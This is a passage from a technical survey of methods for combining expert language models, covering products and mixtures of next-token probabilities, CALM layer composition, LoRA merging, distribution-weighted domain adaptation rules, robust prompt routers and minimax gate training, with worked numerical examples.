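Switching does not help if the next token depends on both of two experts. Suppose a line of verse must end with a word that rhymes with "bright" and names a source of light. A rhyme expert gives "night", "light" and "lamp" the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A subject expert gives them 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. Both experts give "light" 0.49, so every weighted average does too, whether the weights are fixed or come from a gate or a router.

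Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.0098, 0.2401 and 0.0098. Dividing these products by their sum gives "light" a probability of 0.92, and its loss falls from 0.71 to 0.08 nats per token. This combination is called a *product of experts*. It favours tokens that are likely under every expert, while an average favours tokens that are likely under at least one. Normalising is easy for next tokens because the sum covers only the vocabulary, but for complete texts it would have to cover every possible text.

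Bayes' rule shows when multiplying is justified. Let a and b be the evidence that the two experts use, and suppose that a and b are independent once the right token y is known. Then

$$P(y\,|\,a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\,|\,a)\,P(y\,|\,b)}{P(y)}.$$

Each expert's prediction already reflects how common the token is, so the plain product counts its frequency twice. If "light" were three times as common as each of the other words, dividing by P(y) would lower its probability from 0.92 to 0.80. The experts may also not be independent. Two identical experts that both give a token 0.60 provide no more evidence than one, yet their product gives it 0.69.

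A more serious problem is that one expert can make the right token very unlikely even when another expert favors it. Suppose an encyclopedia expert gives the right token 0.90 and a wrong one 0.10, while a code expert, applied to prose outside its domain, gives them 0.0001 and 0.9999. The normalized product gives the right token a probability of 0.0009, a loss of 7.0 nats, while the equal-weight average gives it 0.45, a loss of 0.8 nats. If the code expert's probability were exactly zero, the product's loss would be infinite.

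Raising each expert's probability to a power $w_k$, with the powers summing to one, makes the product more cautious. It leaves identical experts unchanged and gives "light" 0.71 when both powers are 1/2. It also has a simple guarantee. A weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so the sum Z that normalises the product is at most one, and

$$-\log Q(x)=\sum_k w_k\big[-\log\pi_k(x)\big]+\log Z\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\big[-\log\pi_k(x)\big].$$

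The combined model's loss is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. But an expert can have an arbitrarily high loss outside its own domain, so this bound gives little protection in the worst case. A weighted average of the experts' probabilities has a loss at most $-\log w_k$ above that of expert k, where $w_k$ is that expert's weight, however high the other experts' losses are.

A system that could use either rule would need a way to tell whether an expert's low probability on unfamiliar input reflects a real constraint or a lack of relevant training. Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise*, found that an expert's confidence on unfamiliar data can be misleading, and that neither averaging nor choosing the most confident expert suits experts with different specialities. For classification, they train a small network to predict the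 label from all the experts' outputs. This network is not restricted to weighted averages, so it could learn something like a product if the training examples required it. For text generation, they train a classifier to choose one expert for each input, so this method cannot satisfy a constraint that needs two experts. It also assumes that every input comes from one of the known domains.

### When the outputs lack the answer

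Sometimes neither expert's next-token probabilities contain the answer, even though the two models' combined knowledge is enough to work it out. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) built a clean example in *LLM Augmented LLMs*. They assigned integers to 25,000 short strings and trained a small model to replace the strings in an expression with their values. If three strings stood for 10, 22 and 24, the model would rewrite the sum of the first two minus the third as 10 + 22 − 24. A larger model could do arithmetic but had never seen the strings. The task was to go directly from the strings to the answer, which is 8 in this example.

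| Task | Memory model | Arithmetic model | Composed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace strings with values | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Arithmetic on numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic on strings | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The arithmetic model's answer to a question about unknown strings is a guess, and the memory model's is little better. Averaging or multiplying these guesses does not produce the right number. Bansal and colleagues likewise call routing and averaging ineffective when neither model has the required ability. Their composed model connects the two networks' hidden layers, so the arithmetic model can use the strings' values before it answers.

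The experts could also cooperate by writing out the intermediate step. The memory model could write "10 + 22 − 24", and the arithmetic model could then solve it. If their errors were independent, this would succeed in about 72% of cases (0.981 × 0.737). Such a system needs only the experts' outputs and a rule for when to switch models. The limit on a router still applies to every token, but the intermediate text makes the answer easy for the arithmetic model to predict. Bansal and colleagues chose to connect the models' layers instead because combining models through text takes a lot of prompt engineering.

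The composed model's 84.3% is surprisingly high, since the same model solves only 72.0% of the expressions when the numbers are already filled in. Training on the target task could explain this. The training examples covered 20% of the strings, but the paper is inconsistent about what they contained. Its description of the experiment says they only replaced strings with values, while its general account of the method says they included arithmetic on strings. If they included arithmetic, the model would have been trained directly on the tested skill, and the result would be evidence of generalisation to new strings more than of two abilities combining unaided.

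Combining experts cannot supply facts that none of them contains. If the results of a clinical trial were missing from the training data of all three experts in a system, the system cannot provide them, whether it combines the experts' outputs, layers or parameters. The operator then needs new training data or a source where the system can look up the results.

### Combining layers or parameters

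Bansal and colleagues call their method CALM. It leaves both models unchanged and adds trainable connections from a small specialist to a larger general model, the anchor. At regular intervals through the two networks, a learned projection converts the specialist's hidden vectors to the anchor's size. Cross-attention then lets each position in the anchor draw on these vectors and add what it finds to its own:

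$$H_B'=H_B+\mathrm{CrossAttention}\big(H_B,\ \mathrm{proj}(H_A)\big),$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the hidden vectors of the specialist and the anchor. The result passes through the anchor's remaining layers, so the final probabilities do not have to lie between those of the two models.

They tested CALM on school mathematics problems, using Google Translate to put the problems into 25 low-resource languages that the anchor knew poorly. The specialist had trained on text in low-resource languages, and they trained the connections between the two models on about 5% of that data. On ten of the languages, the specialist averaged 5.0% correct, the anchor 22.5% and the composed model 25.0%. The composed model beat both the specialist and the anchor in 18 of the 25 languages. When they instead trained the whole anchor on the low-resource text, it averaged 22.6% on the same ten languages.

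The gain of 2.5 points is modest, and part of it may not come from combining skills. The scores for individual languages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 problems per language and a standard error of nearly 3 points for each score. Bansal and colleagues also adapted the anchor alone, with the same data and as many new parameters as CALM, and it scored 20.9% across the 25 languages, against 21.4% for CALM. CALM's score fell to 19.0% when they replaced the specialist with a model of the same size that lacked the extra language training, and to 17.8% when they used an untrained network. CALM therefore benefits from the specialist's knowledge, but adapting the anchor alone works almost as well on this task.

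The results for code are clearer. On HumanEval, a test of completing short programs, the code specialist solved 19.5% of the problems, the anchor 16.4% and CALM 22.5%. The anchor with as many added parameters as CALM, but without the specialist, solved 18.3%. Training the whole anchor on code worked better than CALM for writing programs. The trained anchor scored 24.3% on HumanEval. On MBPP, which tests writing programs from descriptions, it scored 43.0% and CALM scored 32.2%. But this training made the anchor worse at explaining code. For Python, its score for overlap with reference explanations fell from 30.4 to 18.9, while CALM scored 30.5.

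Another approach is to combine the parameters of two adapted copies of the same model. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, worked with LoRA, a method that adapts a network by adding a small low-rank correction to some of its weight matrices. If the two adaptations are $B_1A_1^\top$ and $B_2A_2^\top$, their method, called CAT, adds

$$\Delta W=\alpha_1B_1A_1^\top+\alpha_2B_2A_2^\top$$

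to each adapted layer and learns a separate pair of coefficients for each layer. Several earlier methods average the factors instead, using $(\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2B_2)(\alpha_1A_1+\alpha_2A_2)^\top$. Multiplying this out produces extra terms such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2B_1A_2^\top$, which pair half of one adaptation with half of the other. Neither adaptation's training involved these terms.

Prabhakar and colleagues mainly tested CAT on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as five pies each cut into 425,558 pieces. The model needs both mathematics and coding skills, because it has to understand the problem and write a Python program that calculates the answer. They trained one adaptation of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model for each skill, then learned the coefficients from a small sample of the two training sets. CAT beat the other merging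 methods by an average of 43%, and it beat training on the pooled data with the same number of trainable parameters by 12%. CAT's training included no examples of the combined task, so this result is better evidence that two separately learned skills can combine than CALM's arithmetic result is.

Prabhakar and colleagues' comparison with pooled training is harder to interpret in their tests of questions about textbooks and manuals. Mixing the book data with the question-answering data failed, so the baseline trained on the books first and on question answering afterwards, which can cause forgetting. The question-answering test also had only 95 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. All the experiments combine exactly two skills, which they name as their main limitation. They also describe earlier work by Akiba and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to merge a Japanese model and a mathematics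 model into one that solves word problems in Japanese.

Some systems join whole blocks of layers. *StitchLLM* (2025) can feed the output of one model's lower layers into the upper layers of another. Cortes and colleagues note that neither CALM nor this kind of stitching has a theoretical guarantee. They also suggest that CALM might need connections between every pair of models, a number that grows with the square of p. Bansal and colleagues instead propose connecting each additional specialist only to the anchor, which takes p − 1 sets of connections, but they leave testing this to future work.

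| Method | What it combines | Examples of the combined task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (Cortes and colleagues) | Probabilities of whole texts | None | Bound on the worst mixture of the known domains |
| Fixed share (Herbster and Warmuth) | Next-token probabilities | None | Loss close to the best split of each text among the experts |
| Product with powers summing to one | Next-token probabilities | None | Loss no higher than the weighted average of the experts' losses |
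| CAT (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Parameters | None | None |
| CALM (Bansal and colleagues) | Hidden layers | Preferably a small set | None |

CAT and CALM lack a guarantee because the output of a merged or connected network is not a known function of the experts' outputs, so no inequality relates its loss to theirs. The network can do better than every expert or much worse. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues' averaged network had a perplexity in the thousands. CALM's declines on the original tasks were small by comparison, such as the fall from 98.1% to 92.9% in replacing strings, but nothing in the method limits them.

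An operator can restore a bound by treating the composed model as one more expert in an equal-weight whole-text average. With p original experts, the loss of this average on any text is at most log(p + 1) above that of the best of the p + 1 models, or 1.39 nats with three experts and one composed model. If only the answer matters, the weights should be equal at the start of the answer, so that a model's poor prediction of the prompt does not reduce its weight. The system has to run every model, and the models need the same vocabulary. The average keeps nearly all of the composed model's advantage on combined tasks, and if that model fails in a known domain, the average's loss on a text is still at most log(p + 1) above that of the domain's own expert.

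## Weighting or choosing experts according to the input

If one of the experts suits an input, the system has to identify that expert from the input alone. Much of the theory for doing this with a worst-case guarantee comes from research on *domain adaptation*, the use of predictors on data that differ from their training data. In that research, the experts predict an answer from an input, such as a star rating from a product review, and the loss is computed only on the answer.

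### The distribution-weighted rule

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (2008), give each expert a weight proportional to the probability that its domain produced the input. If $h_k(x)$ is expert k's prediction for the input x, and $P_k(x)$ is the probability of that input in domain k, the combined prediction is

$$h_z(x)=\sum_k\frac{z_k\,P_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j\,P_j(x)}\;h_k(x).$$

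The starting weights $z_k$ sum to one. When they equal the domain shares, Bayes' rule implies that the fraction is the probability that the input came from domain k. Suppose the prompt "Explain quicksort" is three times as common in the code data as in the encyclopedia data. The code expert gets 0.75 of the weight if the starting weights are equal, but 0.25 if they are 0.1 for code and 0.9 for the encyclopedia.

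The distribution-weighted rule solves Hoffman and colleagues' two-input example, in which *a* occurs only in the first domain, *b* occurs only in the second, and each expert gives the same answer to both inputs. In Mansour and colleagues' earlier version, which uses absolute error, every fixed average has an error of 1/2 on an equal mix of the domains. The rule gives the first expert all the weight on *a*, because *a* never occurs in the second domain, and likewise gives the second expert all the weight on *b*. The error is then zero for any positive starting weights.

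Given a prompt, a whole-text average of language models already weights its experts this way, except that it uses the probability each expert assigns to the prompt instead of $P_k(x)$.

### The guarantee for every mixture

Let ℓ be the highest average loss that any expert has on its own domain. This is a prediction loss, such as absolute error, and not the KL divergence ε. The loss L also has to be convex, so that an average of several predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. If an operator knows the domain shares and uses them as starting weights, then

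$$\sum_x P_\lambda(x)\,L(h_\lambda(x))\;\le\;\sum_x\sum_k\lambda_kP_k(x)\,L(h_k(x))\;\le\;\ell,$$

because $P_\lambda(x)$ cancels the denominator of the rule. The combined system is then at least as good on the mixture as the experts would be if someone sorted the inputs by domain.

Equal starting weights, the obvious choice when the shares are unknown, can multiply the loss. On domain k, the weight of expert j times $P_k(x)$ is at most $P_j(x)$, so the loss is at most the sum of all the experts' losses, or pℓ. Mansour and colleagues give a case with two domains in which the loss is 2ℓ − ℓ², which is nearly double ℓ when ℓ is small.

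Their main theorem is that better starting weights always exist. For some z, the rule's loss is at most ℓ, plus an arbitrarily small amount, on every mixture of the known domains. The proof looks for starting weights that make the loss about equal across domains. Write $L_k(z)$ for the rule's loss on domain k, take a small positive number τ, and update the weights by

$$z_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{z_kL_k(z)+\tau/p}{\sum_jz_jL_j(z)+\tau}.$$

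Apart from the small τ terms, this raises the weight of any domain whose loss is above the weighted average. The new weights are positive, sum to one and depend continuously on the old ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some z stays unchanged. For that z, rearranging gives

$$L_k(z)=\sum_jz_jL_j(z)+\tau-\frac{\tau}{p\,z_k}\;\le\;\sum_jz_jL_j(z)+\tau.$$

The sum on the right is the rule's loss on a mixture whose domain shares are z. Since z is the correct setting for that mixture, the sum is at most ℓ. The loss on each domain is therefore at most ℓ + τ. The same bound holds for every mixture, because this kind of loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its domains.

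The first half of the argument also applies to fixed averages. In the two-input example, a fixed average with equal weights has the same loss on both domains, but that loss is 1/2. The second half does not apply, because a fixed average does not have low loss on a mixture whose shares match the weights.

A slightly different example shows the effect of the starting weights. The first domain contains only *a*, and its expert has an error of 0.1 there. In the second domain, *a* makes up 10% of the inputs and *b* the rest, and its expert has an error of 1 on *a* and none on *b*. Both experts average 0.1 on their own domains. With equal starting weights, the second expert still gets 9% of the weight on *a*, and the loss on the first domain is 0.18. Starting weights of 0.99 and 0.01 lower it to 0.101. The second expert still gets all the weight on *b*, because *b* never occurs in the first domain.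 A fixed average with these weights would give the first expert almost all the weight on both inputs. If the second expert's starting weight were zero, the rule would be undefined on *b*. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by mixing a small uniform distribution into the domain probabilities.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the right z depends on the true answers, so finding it takes examples with known answers from every domain. If a single z has to work for every set of true answers consistent with the experts' losses, Mansour and colleagues can guarantee only a loss of at most 3ℓ. Second, ℓ is the loss of the worst expert. If the code expert has a loss of 0.05 on code and the web expert has a loss of 0.40 on web pages, the theorem allows the combined system a loss of 0.40 on code.

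### Log loss and the assumption of shared answers

Hoffman and colleagues extended the rule to log loss in two versions, which show why the guarantee does not contradict the unavoidable log p loss for complete texts.

The first version sets the weights by the joint probability of the prompt and the answer, $P_k(x,y)$. Its guarantee holds for every mixture, even when the domains answer the same prompt differently, but its outputs may not sum to one. Suppose p domains share one prompt, each has its own answer, and every expert is perfect. The rule then gives each of the p answers a value of one. Dividing by their sum reduces each value to 1/p, which brings back the log p loss.

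The second version does divide by the sum, but it keeps the guarantee only if a given prompt has the same distribution of answers in every domain and each domain gives every prompt and answer at least some minimum probability. The first condition rules out the conflicts that make log p unavoidable. It is reasonable for recognising a dog in a photograph, Hoffman and colleagues' own example, but less so for "Explain quicksort", where the right kind of answer depends on the domain. Their bound for weights based on the prompt alone grows with the difference between the domains' answers, and becomes infinite when the test data contain an answer that one of the domains never gives, even though the prompt occurs there.

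### Finding the weights and estimating the probabilities

Brouwer's theorem shows that a good z exists but gives no method for finding it. Hoffman and colleagues supplied the first algorithm. It minimises the largest gap between the loss on a single domain and the loss on the mixture with shares z:

$$\min_z\;\max_k\;\big[L_k(z)-\textstyle\sum_jz_jL_j(z)\big].$$

The gap is not convex in z, since z appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule. For squared loss and log loss, however, it is the difference of two convex functions, $u_k(z)-v_k(z)$. At each step the algorithm replaces $v_k$ by its tangent at the current z and solves the resulting convex problem. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the replacement can only overstate the gap, and no step increases the largest gap.

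The procedure can stop at a local minimum. The operator can detect this because the largest gap is close to zero for a good z, and any z with that property has the guarantee. Hoffman and colleagues found that their runs reached the global optimum, but they have not proved that this always happens. An anonymous preprint, *Multiple-source adaptation with the Hedge algorithm*, proposes a different method with guaranteed global convergence, using Hedge, which repeatedly multiplies each weight by an exponential function of its recent loss.

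The rule also needs $P_k(x)$, which nobody knows for real text. Mansour and colleagues estimated it from unlabelled reviews in four Amazon product categories and found that estimating it caused no serious trouble. But they set z to the true shares of the test data, so these experiments did not test unknown shares.

The weights depend only on the ratios between the domains' probabilities, so an error common to all the estimates cancels. But an error in the ratios grows with the length of the input. If the estimates overstate code relative to encyclopedia text by 5% per token, the ratio is off by a factor of about 500 after 128 tokens. If the correct ratio is 360,000 to one in favour of encyclopedia text, the encyclopedia expert still keeps 99.9% of the weight. If the two domains are nearly equally likely, however, the same error gives practically all the weight to the code expert.

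A classifier can estimate the ratios directly. Dann, Mansour and colleagues credit this improvement to a 2021 paper by Cortes, Mohri, Suresh and Zhang in *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (2024). A well-calibrated classifier trained on equal amounts of data from each domain outputs $c_k(x)=P_k(x)/\sum_jP_j(x)$, so the rule's weights become $z_kc_k(x)$, rescaled to sum to one. If the classifier gives a prompt 0.7 for encyclopedia, 0.2 for code and 0.1 for web, and the starting weights $z$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the experts get 0.50, 0.43 and 0.07. Telling code from prose is much easier than estimating the probability of a 128-token text. Finding $z$ still requires the difference-of-convex procedure, which Dann and colleagues consider a poor fit for large language models.

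### Test data outside the known mixtures

So far the test data have been some mixture of the known domains. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend the guarantee to any distribution P, with a bound that grows as P moves away from the mixtures. They measure the distance from a mixture Q by

$$d_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\Big[\sum_x\frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)},\qquad \alpha>1,$$

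whose logarithm is the *Rényi divergence*. The measure is 1 when the distributions are equal. It rises with α towards the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), and its logarithm is never smaller than the KL divergence. Let d be its value for the closest mixture, and let M be the highest possible loss on a single input. Hölder's inequality then gives, up to an arbitrarily small addition to ℓ,

$$\text{loss on }P\;\le\;(d\,\ell)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,M^{1/\alpha}.$$

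For a true mixture, d is 1, and the bound approaches the original bound of ℓ as α grows. The bound becomes useless when dℓ reaches M, since no loss can exceed M. With an error rate of 5% and M = 1, that happens at d = 20.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the known domains are identical and the system is wrong on 5% of their inputs. If the inputs it gets wrong are four times as common in the test data, the error rate rises to 20%. For α = 2, this shift has a d of only 1.47, and the bound is 27%. Mansour and colleagues use shifts of this kind to prove that no bound based on d alone can be much better when d is large.

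For long inputs, d is nearly always far too large for the bound to be useful. If the test prompts have 128 tokens and diverge from the closest mixture by 0.1 nats per token, the KL divergence is 12.8 nats per text and d is at least 360,000. The bound is then informative only if the experts' average loss is less than 1/360,000 of the maximum loss.

The bound is also too loose when some inputs are entirely new. Suppose 80% of the test data come from a mixture of the known domains and 20% are texts that none of them could produce. Then d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. But the system has a loss of at most 0.05 on the familiar part, so even if it gets every new text wrong, its overall loss is at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. This figure is more useful to an operator who can estimate how much of the traffic is new. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*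 (2024) similarly assumes that the target is approximately a mixture of the sources, with a remainder that belongs to none of them.

When the probabilities are estimated, the bound depends on two divergences. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, first raise ℓ according to the divergence of each estimate from its true domain, then apply the bound above using the divergence of the test data from the mixtures of estimates. At α = 2 with ℓ = 0.01, M = 1 and both divergence factors equal to 1.5, the first step raises ℓ to 0.12 and the second gives a bound of 0.43. The first step gives a finite value only if each estimate assigns zero probability to inputs its domain cannot produce. Language models assign every text some probability, so the bound is infinite if the true distribution is the empirical one, as in the theory of Cortes and colleagues.

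Unanswered prompts collected from actual users can help an operator adapt the combined model to those users. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses such unlabelled data to fit its robust predictor to the target, although it still assumes that the target's average answer to each input is a mixture of the sources' answers.

### Routing each prompt to one language model

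Giving each input only to the expert whose domain makes it most probable takes less computation than averaging. Mansour and colleagues also show that this rule has a loss of at most pℓ on any mixture of the known domains. But using the rule still requires the domain probabilities.

Dann and colleagues train a router for language models without estimating these probabilities. The router reads a prompt x, gives each expert k a probability $f_k(x)$ and samples one expert to write the answer. A scoring function rates the answer between 0 and 1, for example by the probability that people prefer it to a reference answer. The router's *regret* on a set of prompts is the best single model's average score minus the router's average score. Like the KL divergence, regret adjusts for how hard a domain inherently is.

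Dann and colleagues seek a router that minimizes the highest regret over all possible mixtures of domains. Finding the best single model for every mixture would be awkward, so they measure regret against one of two simpler comparators. One uses the best-scoring expert for each prompt, and the other uses each domain's designated expert for all prompts from that domain.

Option A is the more demanding comparator, but noisy scores inflate it. If two experts each independently have an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 on a prompt, the higher of their scores averages 0.75, though each expert's expected score is only 0.5. Option B avoids this because its comparator is fixed before the scores are observed.

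Training is a game between the router and a set of domain weights, which start equal. In each round:

1. The algorithm samples a prompt from every domain, with scores for all the experts' answers.
2. It computes each domain's regret, the comparator's score minus the router's expected score.
3. It increases the weights of domains with high regret, using Hedge, and rescales all the weights to sum to one.
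4. It updates the router to reduce the weighted regret.

If three domains start with equal weights and have regrets of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, a step size of 2 gives new weights of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The published listing has a minus sign in the exponent. With a positive step size, that would shift weight towards the domains where the router already does well. The final router averages the routers from all rounds. Where this is impractical, Dann and colleagues suggest averaging the routers' parameters instead.

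For Option B, they prove that with high probability the regret of the averaged router on any domain shares λ is at most

$$\sum_k\lambda_kr_k+O\Big(\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2\,C}{n_k}}+\max_k\frac{\lambda_k\,C}{n_k}+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big).$$

Here $r_k$ is expert k's regret on its own domain, $n_k$ is the number of training prompts from that domain, T is the number of rounds, and C is a term that grows with the complexity of the set of possible routers. If each expert is the best model for its domain, the first sum is zero. The square-root term is largest when all the test prompts come from the domain with the least data. It is five times as large for a domain with 400 training prompts as for one with 10,000.

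The proof uses the distribution-weighted rule, though the algorithm never computes it. For known shares λ, a router that picks expert k with probability $\lambda_kP_k(x)/P_\lambda(x)$ gets the same average score as sending every prompt to its own domain's expert, so its regret under Option B is zero. The expected score is linear in the router's probabilities and in the shares. By a minimax theorem, the router can therefore be chosen before the shares, and one router achieves zero regret or less for all shares at once. The proof doesn't need Brouwer's theorem because the score, unlike the earlier prediction loss, is linear in what the learner controls.

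The result assumes that the set of routers is convex, so that an average of two routers is also in the set, and that it contains the distribution-weighted router for all shares. The routers that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not strictly form a convex set, and averaging two networks' parameters does not average their outputs. The analysis also assumes that the same answer to the same prompt earns the same score in every domain. Dann and colleagues say that they can relax this assumption, but if two domains share a prompt and reward opposite answers to it, and only one expert gives each answer, any router has a regret of at least 1/2 on one of the domains.

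A 2025 conference paper, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains*, claims that the router matches the accuracy of the best source model on any mixture. The 2024 theorem supports that claim only up to the estimation terms and the experts' regrets.

### How the robust router performed

Dann and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments on MixInstruct, a benchmark with five datasets and answers from 11 open language models. They scored answers by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. They treated each dataset as a domain and chose the model with the highest average BLEU on it as the domain's expert. The router was a Gemma 2B language model with a new final layer. The baseline had the same training but kept the domain weights equal throughout.

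The router was trained in two ways. "Linear" training maximises the expected score directly. "Log" training treats routing as classification. The correct label is the best-scoring expert for the prompt under Option A and the domain's expert under Option B. The table gives the regret on the worst domain, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Against best expert per prompt: baseline | Robust | Against domain's expert: baseline | Robust |
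|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Option A | 4.60 | 4.28 | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| Linear, Option B | 4.60 | 7.09 | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| Log, Option A | 2.70 | 2.37 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Log, Option B | 7.90 | 7.84 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Dann and colleagues point out that robust training lowered the regret against the chosen comparator in all four cases. Most of the reductions are between 0.3 and 0.6, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs. In one case, linear training with Option B, robust training raised the regret against the best expert per prompt from 4.60 to 7.09. The router matched the domain experts more closely but missed more of the prompts on which another model was better.

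The training method mattered more than the domain weights. Log training with Option A and equal weights had lower regret on both measures than any version of linear training, robust or not. Option A also had lower regret than Option B on Option B's own measure, at 0.49 against 1.08 with linear training and −0.39 against 0.23 with log training. Under Option B, log training teaches the router to classify domains, so the router does not learn which expert answers a particular prompt best. The negative regret under Option A means that choosing by prompt scored higher than always using the domain's expert, even on the worst domain. On this evidence, an operator with scores for every expert should train the router to predict the best expert and treat domain weighting as a smaller refinement.

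### Maximising a score and modelling a distribution

Sampling one expert and letting it write the answer produces the same distribution of answers as averaging the experts' probabilities for complete answers. The two methods differ in how the objective scores that distribution.

Suppose half the people who send a certain prompt want answer A and half want answer B. One expert gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other does the reverse. If the score is the chance of giving the wanted answer, each expert scores 0.5, and so does any mixture of them. In general, a mixture's expected score on this measure is the weighted average of its experts' scores, so for a given prompt some single expert is always at least as good as any mixture. Log loss is convex in the weights, and a mixture can have a lower loss than every expert in it. In this example, either expert alone has a log loss of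 1.20 nats per answer, while an equal average has 0.69.

The two objectives also differ in how they handle rare answers. If one expert scores 0.60 on a prompt and another 0.59, a router trained to maximise the score gains nothing by using the second. A model of the distribution would be penalised for leaving out answers that only the second expert produces, and the penalty would grow without limit as the probability it gave them approached zero. For a chat assistant that needs one good reply, the score is usually the better objective. However, low regret does not bound the KL divergence, so Dann and colleagues' guarantee does not bound the worst-case loss as defined for generative models.

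### Other guarantees and unfamiliar prompts

Many routers come with guarantees that do not protect the weakest domain. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a router that can use language models released after its training and gives an excess-risk bound for it. The bound applies to expected performance over a distribution of prompts, so the router can do badly on a rare domain and still satisfy it. *MESS+* (Woisetschläger et al., 2025) guarantees a minimum service level while reducing cost, but this does not protect the weakest domain either.

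Unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem, because a router has to assign weight to some expert even when none is suitable. Suppose a 128-token legal question reaches a system without a legal expert. If the code expert's loss on the question is 8.0 nats per token and the encyclopedia expert's is 8.2, Bayes' rule gives the code expert all but about a hundred-billionth of the weight. Yet a difference of 0.2 nats per token is weak evidence that the code expert will write the better answer. A domain classifier has the same defect, because its outputs always sum to one. It also does not use the high loss under every expert, which is the only available sign that none is suitable.

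The evidence on how routers handle such prompts is mixed. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025) reports that its router, which finds the nearest match among compact descriptions of the models, generalises well to prompts unlike its training data. The result is empirical, with no worst-case bound. Dekoninck et al. (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, identify good estimates of answer quality as the critical factor in choosing between models, but those estimates are least reliable where training data are sparse.

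The small uniform distribution in the distribution-weighted rule is a safeguard that returns the weights to 1/p when an input is improbable enough in every domain, but it almost never takes effect for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each 128-token text a probability of $e^{-1385}$, far below the $e^{-1024}$ that the code expert gives the legal question. A general language model would make a better background distribution. If it assigned a prompt a much higher probability than any of the experts did, the system could use equal weights or let the general model answer.

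## Training the gate and generating text with it

A gate over complete texts is harder to train than a router that maximises a score, because the combined probabilities must sum to one over all texts. Cortes and colleagues train their gate as a game between three update rules, which they call players. The trained gate needs a complete text to compute its weights, so generating text with it takes further work.

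### The game with an exact constraint

Cortes and colleagues look for the gate with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst mixture is always a single domain, so this minimax problem has the same solution if we replace the divergence from the mixture with the average divergence over domains, $\sum_k\lambda_kD(P_k\,\|\,\pi_g)$. This average is linear in the domain shares λ and convex in the gate's weights. If one player, the adversary, keeps adjusting λ in small steps to raise this divergence and the other keeps adjusting the gate's weights to lower it, the average of their choices over the steps approaches the minimax solution.

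In the exact version, the gate is a table with a weight g(x,k) for every collected text x and expert k. In each round, the adversary raises the shares of the domains with the highest divergence. A gradient step adjusts the gate's weights to lower the weighted divergence, and a projection then replaces the table with the nearest one that satisfies the normalisation constraint.

Theorem 4.1 shows that the average of the tables from all T rounds has a worst-case loss that exceeds the lowest possible by at most a term of order $\sqrt{(\log p)/T}$. In the proof, the adversary's part of this term is $M\sqrt{2(\log p)/T}$, where M is the largest divergence in the game. With three domains (p = 3) and an M of 100 nats per text, bringing that part below 1 nat takes about 22,000 rounds. The projection is a larger obstacle than the number of rounds, since it has to adjust the weights for all texts together.

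### Three players

For large models, Cortes and colleagues use a small neural network with parameters θ as the gate and replace the projection with a penalty. The objective becomes

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\ell_k(\theta)+\mu\,(Z-1),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the gate's average loss on domain k, Z is the sum of $\pi_g(x)$ over texts, and μ is a multiplier that starts at zero. Each training step takes equally many texts from every domain and makes three updates.

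1. The adversary updates the domain shares by exponentiated gradient: $\lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_ke^{\eta_\lambda\ell_k}$, rescaled to sum to one.
2. The multiplier follows the constraint: $\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta_\mu(\bar Z-1)$, where $\bar Z$ is a moving average of the estimates of Z. If the probabilities sum to more than one, μ rises, and high probabilities cost the gate more.
3. The gate changes θ to lower the objective, using the AdamW optimiser.

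With equal shares and $\eta_\lambda = 0.05$, the value in the paper's experiments on real data, the result of one adversary step depends heavily on the unit of loss.

| | Encyclopedia | Code | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| New share, using loss per token | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.343 |
| Loss per text (128 tokens) | 640 | 576 | 717 |
| New share, using loss per text | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.978 |

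The published listing uses the loss per text. With this loss and step size, the adversary moves almost all the weight to one domain in a single step. Anyone reimplementing the method should therefore divide the loss by the text length or use a much smaller step.

The adversary also compares raw losses, although the minimax problem uses KL divergence. Under the theory's empirical distributions, this makes no difference when the datasets are equally large, because a dataset of 80,000 different texts has an unavoidable loss of 11.3 nats per text in any domain. But the inherent unpredictability of web pages then counts as error, so in the earlier example, where web pages had the higher raw loss but code had the higher divergence, the adversary would concentrate on web pages. Subtracting each expert's loss on held-out texts from its own domain would largely correct this.

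Training the gate takes little compute once the experts exist. The experts never change, so an operator can compute the probability of each training text under each expert once and store it. For three experts and 240,000 texts, the operator stores 720,000 numbers.

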